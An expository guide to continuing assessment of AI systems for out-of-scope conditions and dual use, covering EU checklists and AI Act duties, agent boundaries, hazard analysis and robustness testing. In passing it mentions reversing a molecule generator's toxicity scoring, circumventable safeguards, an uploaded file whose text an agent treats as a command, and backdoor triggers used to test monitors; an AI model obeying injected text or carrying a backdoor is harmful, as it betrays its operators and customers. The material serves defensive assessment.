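# Continuing assessment of AI systems for unexpected situations and dual use

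## What continuing assessment covers and who must do it

Continuing assessment of an AI system means finding out how the system behaves in conditions its makers didn't plan for, and whether someone could use it to do serious harm. It starts before release and continues for as long as anyone uses the system. It applies to models that read chest X-rays, software that drives cars and programs that propose new molecules, as well as to chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, often by operating other software). Engineers at the company that builds the system do some of this work, and so do the hospital or bank that buys it, outside testers and regulators.

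The European Commission set up an independent expert group in June 2018. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, with a pilot checklist for companies that included an early statement of the task. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, an online guide, reproduces two neighbouring questions from the checklist: "Did you verify how your system behaves in unexpected situations and environments?" and "Did you consider to what degree your system could be dual-use?" A dual-use system has legitimate uses but could also materially help someone cause serious harm. A follow-up question asked whether the company had taken suitable measures to prevent this, which might go as far as not publishing the research or not deploying the system.

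### From the pilot checklist to the final one

The pilot ran through the second half of 2019, and over 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in July 2020, with both questions reworded.

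The group replaced the question about unexpected situations with questions about whether faults, defects, outages, attacks or misuse could lead the system to do damage, and whether the company had identified threats to the system, including environmental ones. It also asked about tested fallback plans and fault tolerance, such as a second system running in parallel. The dual-use question became one about whether the company had assessed the risk of malicious use, misuse or inappropriate use. None of the final questions contains the word "dual-use", and this part of the list no longer includes the suggestion that a company might decide not to publish or deploy.

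The change was partly a loss. To answer the 2019 question about unexpected situations, a company has to run the system in some and watch what happens, but it could answer most of the 2020 replacements without running the system at all. The final list does ask whether the company tested its system by attacking it, but under the heading of security. "Misuse" is also a broader term than "dual-use", since it covers both a nurse who trusts a risk score too much and a person trying to make a poison.

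But the final list covers assessment over time much better than the pilot did. A company could have answered the two pilot questions once, before launch, and never returned to them. In the final list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked for a process that measures risks continuously, a way of judging when a change to the system merits a new review of its robustness and safety, and a channel through which suppliers, users and workers can report vulnerabilities.

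### Accident and design

The questions about unexpected situations and dual use belong together because both concern what a system does beyond its intended use. Suppose a hospital's X-ray model was trained on images of adults from one manufacturer's scanner. If the hospital buys a different scanner, or someone enters an image of a child, the model may still return a confident answer. People can also go beyond the intended use deliberately, as when a chemist takes a molecule generator designed to avoid toxic compounds and reverses the scoring so that it favors them. In both cases, the assessor has to start with a clear account of the intended use.

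The two problems still need different tests. In the X-ray case the system fails at its job, while the chemist's scheme works only if the system is good at its job. Better toxicity prediction therefore makes the generator safer for drug research and more helpful to a poisoner. Odd images reach a hospital at some rate, and an assessor can estimate how often the model gets them wrong, but an attacker searches for one input that works and reuses it. A failure rate of one input in ten thousand might therefore be tolerable in the hospital but mean very little for a filter that someone is trying to get around.

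### Terms, and the difference between a model and a system

The *operator* is whoever is responsible for a system at a given stage, either the *provider*, who builds and supplies it, or the *deployer*, who uses it. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

A *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A *system* is the model plus everything built around it, including its instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the databases and tools it can use, the sensors or screens that connect it to the world, and the rules about who may log in. A pharmacy's question-and-answer page and a coding agent with permission to run programs can use the same language model, but an assessor who tests one learns little about the damage the other could do.

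The distinction matters even more for misuse, because many protections belong to the system and no longer apply when someone takes the model out of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can tamper with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and run them with no oversight. It puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

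The rest of the working vocabulary is as follows.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Intended conditions | The inputs, users, environment, tools and tasks for which the provider designed and tested a system |
| Operational design domain | The engineering term, from automated driving, for a written specification of the intended conditions |
| Unexpected situation | Any input, environment, fault or use outside the intended conditions, whether or not anyone foresaw it |
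| Threat profile | A description of who might misuse a system, the steps they would need, which steps the system helps with, and the harm that could follow |
| Marginal risk | The risk a system adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools |
| Uplift | The measured gain in a person's success at a task when they have the AI system, compared with a stated baseline |
| Elicitation | The effort testers put into drawing out the best performance a system is capable of |
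| Safeguard | A measure meant to prevent misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, or limits on who has access |
| Red team | People or programs with permission to make a system fail or to defeat its safeguards |
| Drift | A change over time in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that makes earlier test results less reliable |
| Trigger | An event or date, fixed in advance, that obliges the operator to assess the system again |

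Here, a situation can be "unexpected" even if engineers know that it occurs. For example, snow is unexpected for a driving system that the provider designed and tested only for dry roads.

### Why one test before release is not enough

A test result describes one version of a system, facing certain inputs, against testers who knew certain tricks. All of that moves after release.

The conditions in which an AI system operates change, as when hospitals replace scanners or cities repaint roads. Sometimes the system itself causes the change. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asked companies whether a system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind its training. For example, if a bank's model turns down a whole class of borrowers, the bank stops learning whether those people would have repaid.

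Users also change as new groups adopt a tool and existing users become used to it. People who have had a tool for a year rely on it more than they did in the first week, and they use it for tasks that nobody tested. Bengio and colleagues describe a sharp rise in the deployment of agents during 2025. The agents also became more autonomous, so more organisations are now giving them tasks in which a mistake directly affects other systems.

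Providers also update models, and an update that improves one skill can damage another. The expert group's glossary describes this problem in systems that keep learning during use, where training on new information can interfere with what the model learned before. This is called catastrophic forgetting. When a deployer accesses a model over the internet, the provider may also replace the version the deployer tested, so the test results describe a model the deployer no longer uses.

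Attackers' knowledge changes fastest. Once one person posts a way around a safeguard, everyone has it. Bengio and colleagues report that developers are releasing models that beat PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical misuse benchmarks, with safeguards that people can consistently circumvent. They also report that new cyber capabilities abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. A high benchmark score does not mean that someone can make a weapon with the model, and defenders can also use a list of vulnerabilities. Even so, a provider that judged its safeguards adequate in January has little reason to assume they are still adequate in July.

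Testing before release remains just as important. For an open-weight model, it may be the last test that can prevent harm, because the provider cannot recall the copies. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus grouped its research topics under risk assessment, development and control. The 2026 edition added societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures and misuse that get through, arguing that recent incidents show prevention alone is not enough. It also argues that existing methods could have prevented many of those incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them.

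### Who must do what in the European Union

The expert group's checklists were voluntary, but the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, makes part of the same work compulsory. Its heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which come in two kinds. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by those laws, such as a lift, or is itself such a product, as some medical software is. Separate rules govern general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose *systemic risk*. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

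The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027. Days before the first of those dates, lawmakers postponed both sets through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They said they did so because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were both late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an EU law "in force" may still be in its transition period, and that regulators can enforce a provision only once it becomes "applicable". Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are published.

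| Article | Who carries the duty | What they must do | Applicable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, covering intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |
| 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Reach a suitable level of accuracy, of robustness to errors and faults, and of resistance to attack | Same dates as Article 9 |
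| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and report risks | Same dates as Article 9 |
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
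| 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, under a written plan | See below |

Articles 9, 26 and 72 create a cycle of assessment shared by the provider and the deployer. Under Article 9, the provider identifies the risks of normal use, estimates those that could come from foreseeable misuse, and chooses measures against them. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system while using it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 72 requires the provider to gather such reports along with other performance data, and the provider uses what it learns in the Article 9 process. This division makes sense because the provider can retrain the model and the deployer sees the patients. If the deployer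 reports nothing, the provider lacks much of the information it needs about the system in use.

Deployers can become providers without realising it. Under Article 25, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, work similarly. According to Data Protection Report, any organisation that has developed a chatbot under its own brand counts as a provider under those rules.

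The Omnibus's new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, illustrates the split. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that a provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant to produce such material, or by selling one with inadequate safeguards if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so accidental output does not count. Providers are therefore responsible for both accidents and misuse, and they must keep fixing ways around the safeguards as people observe or report them.

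The date for Article 72 is less clear than the others. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 72 is not in that chapter, so Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists post-market monitoring among the duties in force since 2 August 2026. However, the monitoring is meant to check compliance with Chapter III requirements that do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are postponed too. On the most natural reading, the duty has little practical content before then. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Omnibus removed the obligation to follow a Commission template, so a provider may now choose the form of its monitoring plan.

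Article 55 is therefore the only one of the five provisions that clearly has force today. It also comes closest to the old dual-use question, because the systemic risks described in the Act's recitals include help with weapons development and offensive cyber capabilities. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The voluntary code describes one way to meet the duty, including when to evaluate a model again.

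Several systems fall between these rules. A molecule generator for drug research may match no use in Annex III and come nowhere near the size of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so that neither Article 9 nor Article 55 reaches it, however well it would serve a poisoner. Cars come under vehicle law, which is to take in requirements like those of Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", as the European Parliament and Council put it. And a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply generally stays outside them unless its design changes significantly afterwards, as Legal 500 reports. That is an awkward test for continuing assessment. A hospital's patients can drift a long way from the training data while the design of the model stays exactly as it was. (Medical-device law has its own monitoring duties, which soften the problem there. A recruitment tool has no such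 backstop.)

### The United States

Congress has passed no general counterpart to the AI Act, and the federal approach is mainly voluntary. The central document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published in January 2023. Companies can ignore it without breaking federal law. The framework addresses many of the same topics as Articles 9, 15 and 72 of the AI Act. Organisations that follow it document how far a system's results hold beyond the conditions it was developed in, check that it can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, and monitor it in use.

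Binding federal duties come mostly from regulators of particular industries. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI software that counts as a medical device, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Arrangements for large language models have been looser. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements giving a Commerce Department institute access to their new models for testing before and after release. An American developer that offers such a model in Europe must meet Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk, but general federal law imposes no equivalent duty.

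## Writing down the intended conditions and what could fall outside them

A description of the intended use has to be detailed enough to test against. A tester who reads only "for use by radiologists" can't tell whether to worry about portable scanners or hospitals that compress images before storing them.

### Operational design domains

Engineers who build automated cars have had the most practice at writing down intended conditions. They write an operational design domain, which lists the road types, speeds, weather, light and surrounding traffic that a driving system should be able to handle. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, both define the term. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) prefers the UL 4600 definition as more precise.

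A useful specification gives a measurable range for each condition, such as "rain up to 2.5 millimetres an hour" rather than "light rain", which testers interpret differently. For each range, the author notes the test that supports it or says that there isn't one. Some conditions are harmless separately but dangerous together, so the document also names the combinations it excludes, such as rain at night. It then explains how to detect that the system has left its intended conditions and what should happen next.

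A car can block its automated mode from starting in snow, but snow can begin halfway through a trip. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a vehicle also needs an acceptably safe response for when an unforeseen event forces it out of the conditions it was designed for at short notice.

In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, the National Academies warn that models cannot reliably detect inputs outside their training data. A model with no training data from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold, and its output may sound as confident as ever. Gradual changes, such as dirt building up on a sensor, are even harder to detect. Where possible, the operator should therefore check whether the model has left its domain using information it can get without the model, such as a thermometer reading, the scanner's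 model number or the patient's date of birth.

### A boundary for an agent

A language model accepts any text, so physical limits do less to keep it within its intended conditions. How hard those conditions are to write down depends on the agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet, from domain-specific agents, which support a narrower range of tasks. An operator can list the tasks of a domain-specific agent, but for a general-purpose agent it is more practical to limit which files, networks, accounts and money it can access.

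For either kind, the specification should cover users, languages, data sources, tools, permissions and load. Data sources include whatever the tools return, such as the text of a web page, because an agent adds a tool's output to its working text and acts on it later. Tools and permissions need separate entries because an agent can have access to an order system without having authority to spend €50,000 through it. Load means how many people use the agent at once and how long their conversations run. It can affect what users do as well as how fast the system runs, since a customer who gets a slow reply may click "confirm" twice.

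Suppose a laboratory supplier wants an agent to answer customers' questions and take their orders. Its boundary might look like this.

| Condition | Inside the boundary | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Logged-in staff of registered laboratories | Private individuals, anonymous visitors, other companies' agents |
| Languages | English and German | All others, and messages that mix languages |
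| Tasks | Questions about products, prices, delivery and storage; orders | First aid, experimental design, instructions for making chemicals |
| Data sources | Catalogue, current safety data sheets, stock database, order lists that customers upload | The web, superseded data sheets, other uploads |
| Tools | Catalogue search, stock check, order form | E-mail, web browser, running code |
| Permissions | Submit an order of up to €5,000 once the customer confirms it | Larger orders, restricted chemicals, new delivery addresses |
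| Load | Up to 200 conversations at once, each up to 40 messages | Anything above that |

When a request falls outside the boundary, the agent should pass it to the sales desk, or to an emergency number if someone is hurt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends that agents in high-stakes uses ask for clarification or decline to answer rather than be confidently wrong. But an agent can only do this if it recognises that the request is outside the boundary. The supplier therefore enforces what it can in ordinary software, so the order system rejects any order over €5,000 whatever the agent submits.

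*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) proposes a more general version of this idea, in which designers identify a field's technical, regulatory and institutional constraints and put them in a form the AI system can use. A spending limit is easy to express this way, but a ban on first-aid advice is much harder to enforce because software has to interpret the customer's words to know that the ban applies. Testers should spend more time on limits that depend on this kind of interpretation.

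### Hazards without a fault

A system can do harm while every part of it works as designed. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that remain when there is no fault, while an older series of standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a car's electronics, such as a failed chip or a software bug. The hazards in ISO 21448 come from a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that the specification left something out or the technology isn't good enough. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that exposes the insufficiency. If the supplier's agent handles Polish badly, that is the insufficiency, and a question in Polish is the triggering condition. The standard also covers foreseeable mistakes by users, such as a driver thinking that the automation is on when it is off.

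The standard sorts situations into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an English question about the price of a flask. Check that it stays safe. | Area 2: a question in Polish about storing acid. Estimate the risk, then change the design or restrict its use. |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a harmless request that nobody has thought of. | Area 3: a dangerous request that nobody has thought of. Search for cases, and show that the remaining risk is low enough. |

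Testing is meant to shrink the unknown hazardous area. When a tester discovers a dangerous case, it becomes a known hazard that engineers can work on, and after a successful fix it joins the known safe cases. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers get from analysis to test. They identify a possible insufficiency, write a scenario that would expose it, and turn the scenario into a concrete test with a criterion for passing.

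Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the areas represent numbers of situations, not amounts of risk. Removing fifty ways of scratching a bumper shrinks the hazardous area more than removing one way of hitting a pedestrian, even though the second change does more for safety. The standard offers 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk but sets no limit on the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). Each developer has to choose a limit and justify it, for instance by comparison with accident statistics.

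ISO excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse from the standard. Its 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who uses a fake hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. An assessor who applies the four areas to an AI system therefore also needs a threat profile for people who mean to cause harm.

### Guide words

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed a method in the 1960s for finding out what could go wrong in a plant. A team takes each step of a process and applies a short list of words to it, such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than". Engineers call this a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. It works on software too:

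1. Break the system's work into steps and write down what each should achieve. For the supplier, one step is "the agent submits the order that the customer confirmed".
2. Apply a guide word to the step to produce a deviation.
3. Ask what could cause the deviation. If nobody can think of a cause, note that and move on.
4. Trace what would follow, and check whether an existing protection would stop it.
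5. Decide on a test, a change to the design, or a written reason for doing nothing.

Here, "no" means the order never reaches the warehouse, although the agent has told the customer it did. "More" means two identical orders, or 100 bottles when the customer wanted ten. "Late" means the order goes through after the customer calls to cancel. "Other than" means the customer receives acid at the wrong concentration, or another laboratory gets the bill.

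The words are crude, and most of the value comes from discussing causes. The team should include both the engineer who built the agent, who may not know that customers cancel by telephone, and the warehouse manager, who does.

The method also depends on the list of steps, and an agent that chooses its own steps may do something that isn't on the list. Going through one step at a time can also hide problems that arise between two parts of a system, even when each part works as intended.

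### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it. The analyst first lists the losses that matter, such as injury or a breach of the law, and the system states that could lead to them. For the supplier, one such state is "a restricted chemical leaves the warehouse without approval".

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. Managers set the agent's permissions, the agent submits orders to the order system, and the order system instructs the warehouse. Stock levels and customers' replies flow back to the agent. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller

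- fails to give it;
- gives it when it shouldn't;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why each of these might happen, including missing or misleading feedback.

Suppose a customer asks for two restricted chemicals in one conversation and a member of staff approves the first. The order system records the approval against the whole conversation, because its designers expected only one restricted item at a time. The agent finds a valid approval and submits both orders. Every part has worked as designed, and a test of the language model alone would probably not reveal the problem.

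*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to an AI tool that itself performs hazard analysis. The controllers in its diagram include the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a report e-mailed before validation errors are resolved, and a tampered description that steers the analysis. These failures are fairly mundane, and most occur in the software and procedures around the model.

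STPA takes a lot of time. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built free software that uses language models for some of the work, and they report high accuracy in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They validated it on analyses that engineers and researchers had already built. This is good evidence that the software saves labour, but weaker evidence that it would find a hazard the engineers had missed.

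### Ten deviations, in order

The supplier's team uses both methods and finds more deviations than it can test at once. It scores each for likelihood, from 1 (less than once a year) to 5 (daily), and for severity, from 1 (an annoyance) to 5 (someone could die). It then ranks the deviations by the product of the two scores, putting the more severe one first in a tie. All the scores here are invented.

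| Rank | Deviation | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer reports a spill on someone's skin, and the agent improvises first aid | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | A customer writes in Polish, and the agent mistranslates a hazard warning | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | The agent gives storage advice from a superseded data sheet | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | A customer asks for "the usual", and the agent orders the wrong concentration | 4 | 3 | 12 |
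| 5 | The agent submits a restricted chemical under an approval for something else | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | In a long conversation, the agent loses an early instruction such as "deliver only on weekdays" | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | An uploaded order list contains text that the agent treats as a command | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | The agent replies slowly, the customer confirms twice, and two orders go out | 4 | 2 | 8 |
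| 9 | The agent shows one laboratory another's prices | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | The stock database is down, and the agent guesses what is available | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The scores are guesses until the team can replace them with records of real use. Multiplying likelihood by severity also gives a rare disaster much the same score as a frequent nuisance. If the team had given the restricted chemical a likelihood of 1, its score would have been 5, putting it at the bottom of the list. So the supplier adds a rule to test everything of severity 5, whatever its score.

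Likelihoods can also depend on one another. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 requires developers to consider whether a triggering condition is more common in the scenarios where it can do harm. The supplier has this problem in December, when laboratories spend the rest of their budgets. The agent is slowest when orders are largest, so duplicate orders become more frequent and more expensive.

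### Testing combinations

Each row of the table describes one thing going wrong, but some failures happen only when several conditions occur together. The supplier picks ten factors that could affect the agent: the user's role, language, product type, kind of question, order size, length of conversation, age of the data sheet, type of upload, state of the stock database, and load. It gives each factor four values, which makes 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take about two years.

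Covering every *pair* of values takes far fewer tests. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors, so at least 16 tests are needed, and 25 are enough. Mathematicians call a table of tests that covers every pair a *covering array*. Grömping (2025), in *Generalizing a Sherwood (2008) construction for mixed level covering arrays*, cites a construction that fits thirteen four-valued factors into 25 tests, and a tester with ten factors can ignore three of the columns.

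With only 25 tests, at least 39 of the 64 combinations of values for any three factors go untested. If the agent gives bad storage advice only when the customer writes in German, the data sheet is old and the conversation is long, a pairwise set may never include a test with all three conditions.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a typical failure. In one web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused about 40 per cent of failures, two values together another 30 per cent, and three or fewer almost 90 per cent. A pairwise set could have missed nearly a third of them. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found a similar pattern across several kinds of software and concluded that pairwise testing is not sufficient. For ten factors with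 four values each, covering every combination of three values takes 151 tests, while purely random testing needs more than 900. The supplier can run 151 tests in an afternoon, so it has little reason to stop at 25.

These figures come from conventional software, and failures of language models may not follow the same pattern. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so one run of each combination is weak evidence. Someone also has to know the right answer to every test. NIST describes checking for crashes as the cheapest solution, but a language model seldom crashes. Its wrong answers read just like right ones, so the supplier needs a chemist to write, or at least check, the expected answers.

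An operator that already has a set of tests doesn't need to start again. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to calculate what share of the combinations a set of tests covers, however the tests were chosen. The supplier could apply this method to conversations from a pilot and find, for example, that no customer had uploaded a file while the stock database was down.

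### What nobody thought to list

All of these methods depend on what the team can imagine, and by definition nobody can list the unforeseen. A covering array can include every combination of its ten factors and still miss failures caused by an eleventh.

But people can often foresee a type of problem without foreseeing the specific event. *Measuring Robustness*, a discussion tool for British defence projects, makes this point about future battlefields, where the details are hard to predict but the general uncertainties are clear. The supplier knows that manufacturers recall chemicals, so it can test what the agent does when a product disappears from the catalogue mid-order, even though it can't know which chemical will be recalled next year. A good fallback also helps, because handing over to the sales desk works for many problems that nobody has identified.

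The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) recommends grouping the infinite range of possible tests into scenarios, then assessing the risk of the scenarios left out. The second step is useful because the team has to write down what it decided not to test, but it can't cover a factor that nobody recognised. The National Academies give an example that someone had to find by experiment: slight noise in a sensor's signal, invisible to a person, can make a model misclassify an image.

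Open-ended exploration can help find such factors. Testers get a goal and some time but no script, or a program varies the inputs at random. Real use can also reveal them. Reichenbächer and colleagues are developing a method for describing the drives that ordinary production cars record, so that engineers can learn which situations occur on the road and how often. Similarly, the supplier can read transcripts. It may find that customers paste in whole e-mail threads in which three people disagree about what to order. Nobody had listed the number of people in a message as a factor, but the supplier can now add it to the covering array.

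Exploration is a poor way to show that few dangers remain. If a tester finds nothing new for a week, the agent may be sound, or the tester may have run out of ideas. Testers with the same background tend to try the same things, so the supplier should give some of the testing hours to a working chemist and some to a person who has never ordered a reagent.

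## Testing behaviour outside the intended conditions

For each deviation on their list, testers have to produce the condition, or a good imitation of it, and record what the system does. They also have to decide what good behaviour looks like, because outside the intended conditions there may be no correct answer to compare with, as when a diagnostic system is given a blank X-ray.

### What to score

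Suppose the laboratory supplier's stock database goes down while a customer is placing an order. A tester can score the agent on four things.

| Score | Question for the tester | A pass in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Is everything the system said and did right? | The agent quotes the right price and doesn't invent a stock figure |
| Recognition | Did the system's behaviour change when the conditions did? | It tells the customer that it can't see current stock |
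| Safe fallback | Did it move to a state that limits the harm? | It holds the order instead of submitting it |
| Timely handover | Did a person get the case early enough to act? | The sales desk has the order and the conversation within five minutes |

It's best to keep the four scores separate. An agent that correctly guesses "in stock" gets the right result but fails on recognition, and the same guess may be wrong next week. An agent that passes every conversation to the sales desk would do well on fallback and handover but be useless, so the tester also includes ordinary cases and counts needless handovers.

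The deadline for a handover depends on the task. A customer asking about flasks can wait a few minutes, but someone with acid on their skin can't. The tester should set the deadline before running the test and time the handover until a person is able to act, which may be well after the system sends its alert.

### Degraded inputs

A *perturbation test* takes inputs with known answers and damages them by measured amounts. For a hospital's X-ray model, it could go like this:

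1. Collect images that the provider didn't use in training and whose diagnoses radiologists have confirmed.
2. List the kinds of damage the hospital can expect, such as underexposure, blur from a patient moving, and heavy file compression.
3. Apply each kind at five strengths, from barely visible to so bad that a radiologist would ask for a new image.
4. At each strength, record the model's accuracy, its stated confidence, and how many images the system rejects.
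5. Find the strength at which accuracy drops below the hospital's minimum, and the strength at which the system starts rejecting images.

The gap between the two strengths in the last step matters most. If accuracy becomes unacceptable at level 2 but the system accepts everything up to level 4, radiologists will get unreliable answers without warning at the levels in between. The hospital can close the gap without changing the model, for instance by using ordinary software to check how heavily each file is compressed.

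A radiologist should also look at some of the damaged images. Strong blur can erase a hairline fracture, and it is then no longer fair to expect anyone to answer "fracture".

The National Academies warn that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data a model receives, so a hospital has reason to retest a model after the manufacturer updates its scanner's software. The National Academies also recommend testing the monitor meant to detect drops in a model's performance. Their example is a backdoor, a weakness that an attacker plants in the training data and later activates with a trigger. Testers can't try every trigger, so they simulate an attack that makes the model fail and check that the monitor detects the failure. They can use the same method to check that the monitor detects failures caused by a dirty lens.

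Artificial damage to images tends to be more uniform than real damage. A program blurs a whole image evenly, whereas a faulty detector might leave the same streak on every image, and a loose cable might cause trouble only when someone moves the machine. Photographs of real faults from the maintenance department are a good supplement to the artificial ones. Because a perturbation test starts with images the hospital already has, it can't show how the model performs on patients unlike those in the images.

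### New places and populations

Testing a model outside its intended conditions requires data from sources that weren't used to train it. Developers commonly split one collection of data at random, train the model on most of it and test it on the rest. In medical imaging, this puts images from the same hospitals and scanners in both parts, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a new hospital.

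A better method is to hold out whole hospitals. With data from five, the provider trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested on each hospital. Suppose the five accuracies are 91, 90, 92, 89 and 74 per cent. The average of about 87 per cent looks tolerable, but accuracy at a sixth hospital could be closer to 74. The provider can now investigate why accuracy was lower at that one hospital, where staff may, for example, take most images with portable scanners.

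Holding out hospitals also exposes shortcuts. If one hospital in the training data treats much sicker patients than the others and prints a small marker in the corner of its images, a model can score well by linking the marker to disease. This shortcut raises the score on a random split, because some test images carry the marker, but it doesn't help at a hospital with no marker.

A hospital that deploys a model usually can't retrain it, but it can run the model on its own patients for a few weeks while staff work as usual without seeing the output. It can then compare the model's answers with the final diagnoses. The hospital should break the results down by age, sex, scanner and any other factor that could matter locally, though a result from 20 patients is very rough.

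Comparing a model's accuracy across hospitals can mislead if they record diagnoses differently. If one hospital writes "pneumonia" when a doctor suspects it and another waits for a laboratory test, the model's measured accuracy will differ between them even if it detects pneumonia equally well at both. A silent trial, in which doctors don't see the model's output, also can't test what happens when they see it and start to rely on it.

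### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An operator can try to catch unfamiliar inputs before they reach the model. A detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data, and the operator sends any input that scores above a chosen threshold to a person. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also sends more ordinary ones to that person.

The usual summary of this trade-off is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of ordinary inputs wrongly stopped, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores inputs at random has 0.5.

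Suppose the hospital's model is for adults, and a detector gives four adult images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three images of children scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a child's image with an adult's, and the child's image has the higher score in 11 of them, all except the pair with 0.4 for the child and 0.6 for the adult. The AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

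However, the hospital has to work at one threshold. At 0.5, this detector misses one child in three and wrongly stops one adult in four. When children's images are rare, most alerts can be false even with a better detector. Suppose one catches 90 per cent of children's images and wrongly stops only 5 per cent of adults'. If the hospital processes 1,000 images a day and ten are of children, the detector will catch nine children and stop about 50 adults. Around five alerts in six will be false, and busy staff may learn to click past them. A test report should therefore give the catch rate and the number of false alerts per day at the threshold the hospital will use.

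The AUROC also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. Almost any detector can separate chest X-rays from holiday photographs. Chest X-rays of adults taken on a different manufacturer's scanner are a much fairer test, and much more likely to occur in practice.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Driving systems have to handle sequences of events rather than single images. Testers can't stage thousands of near-collisions on public roads, so they use simulators. But a competent system fails so rarely that random simulations will consist almost entirely of uneventful journeys.

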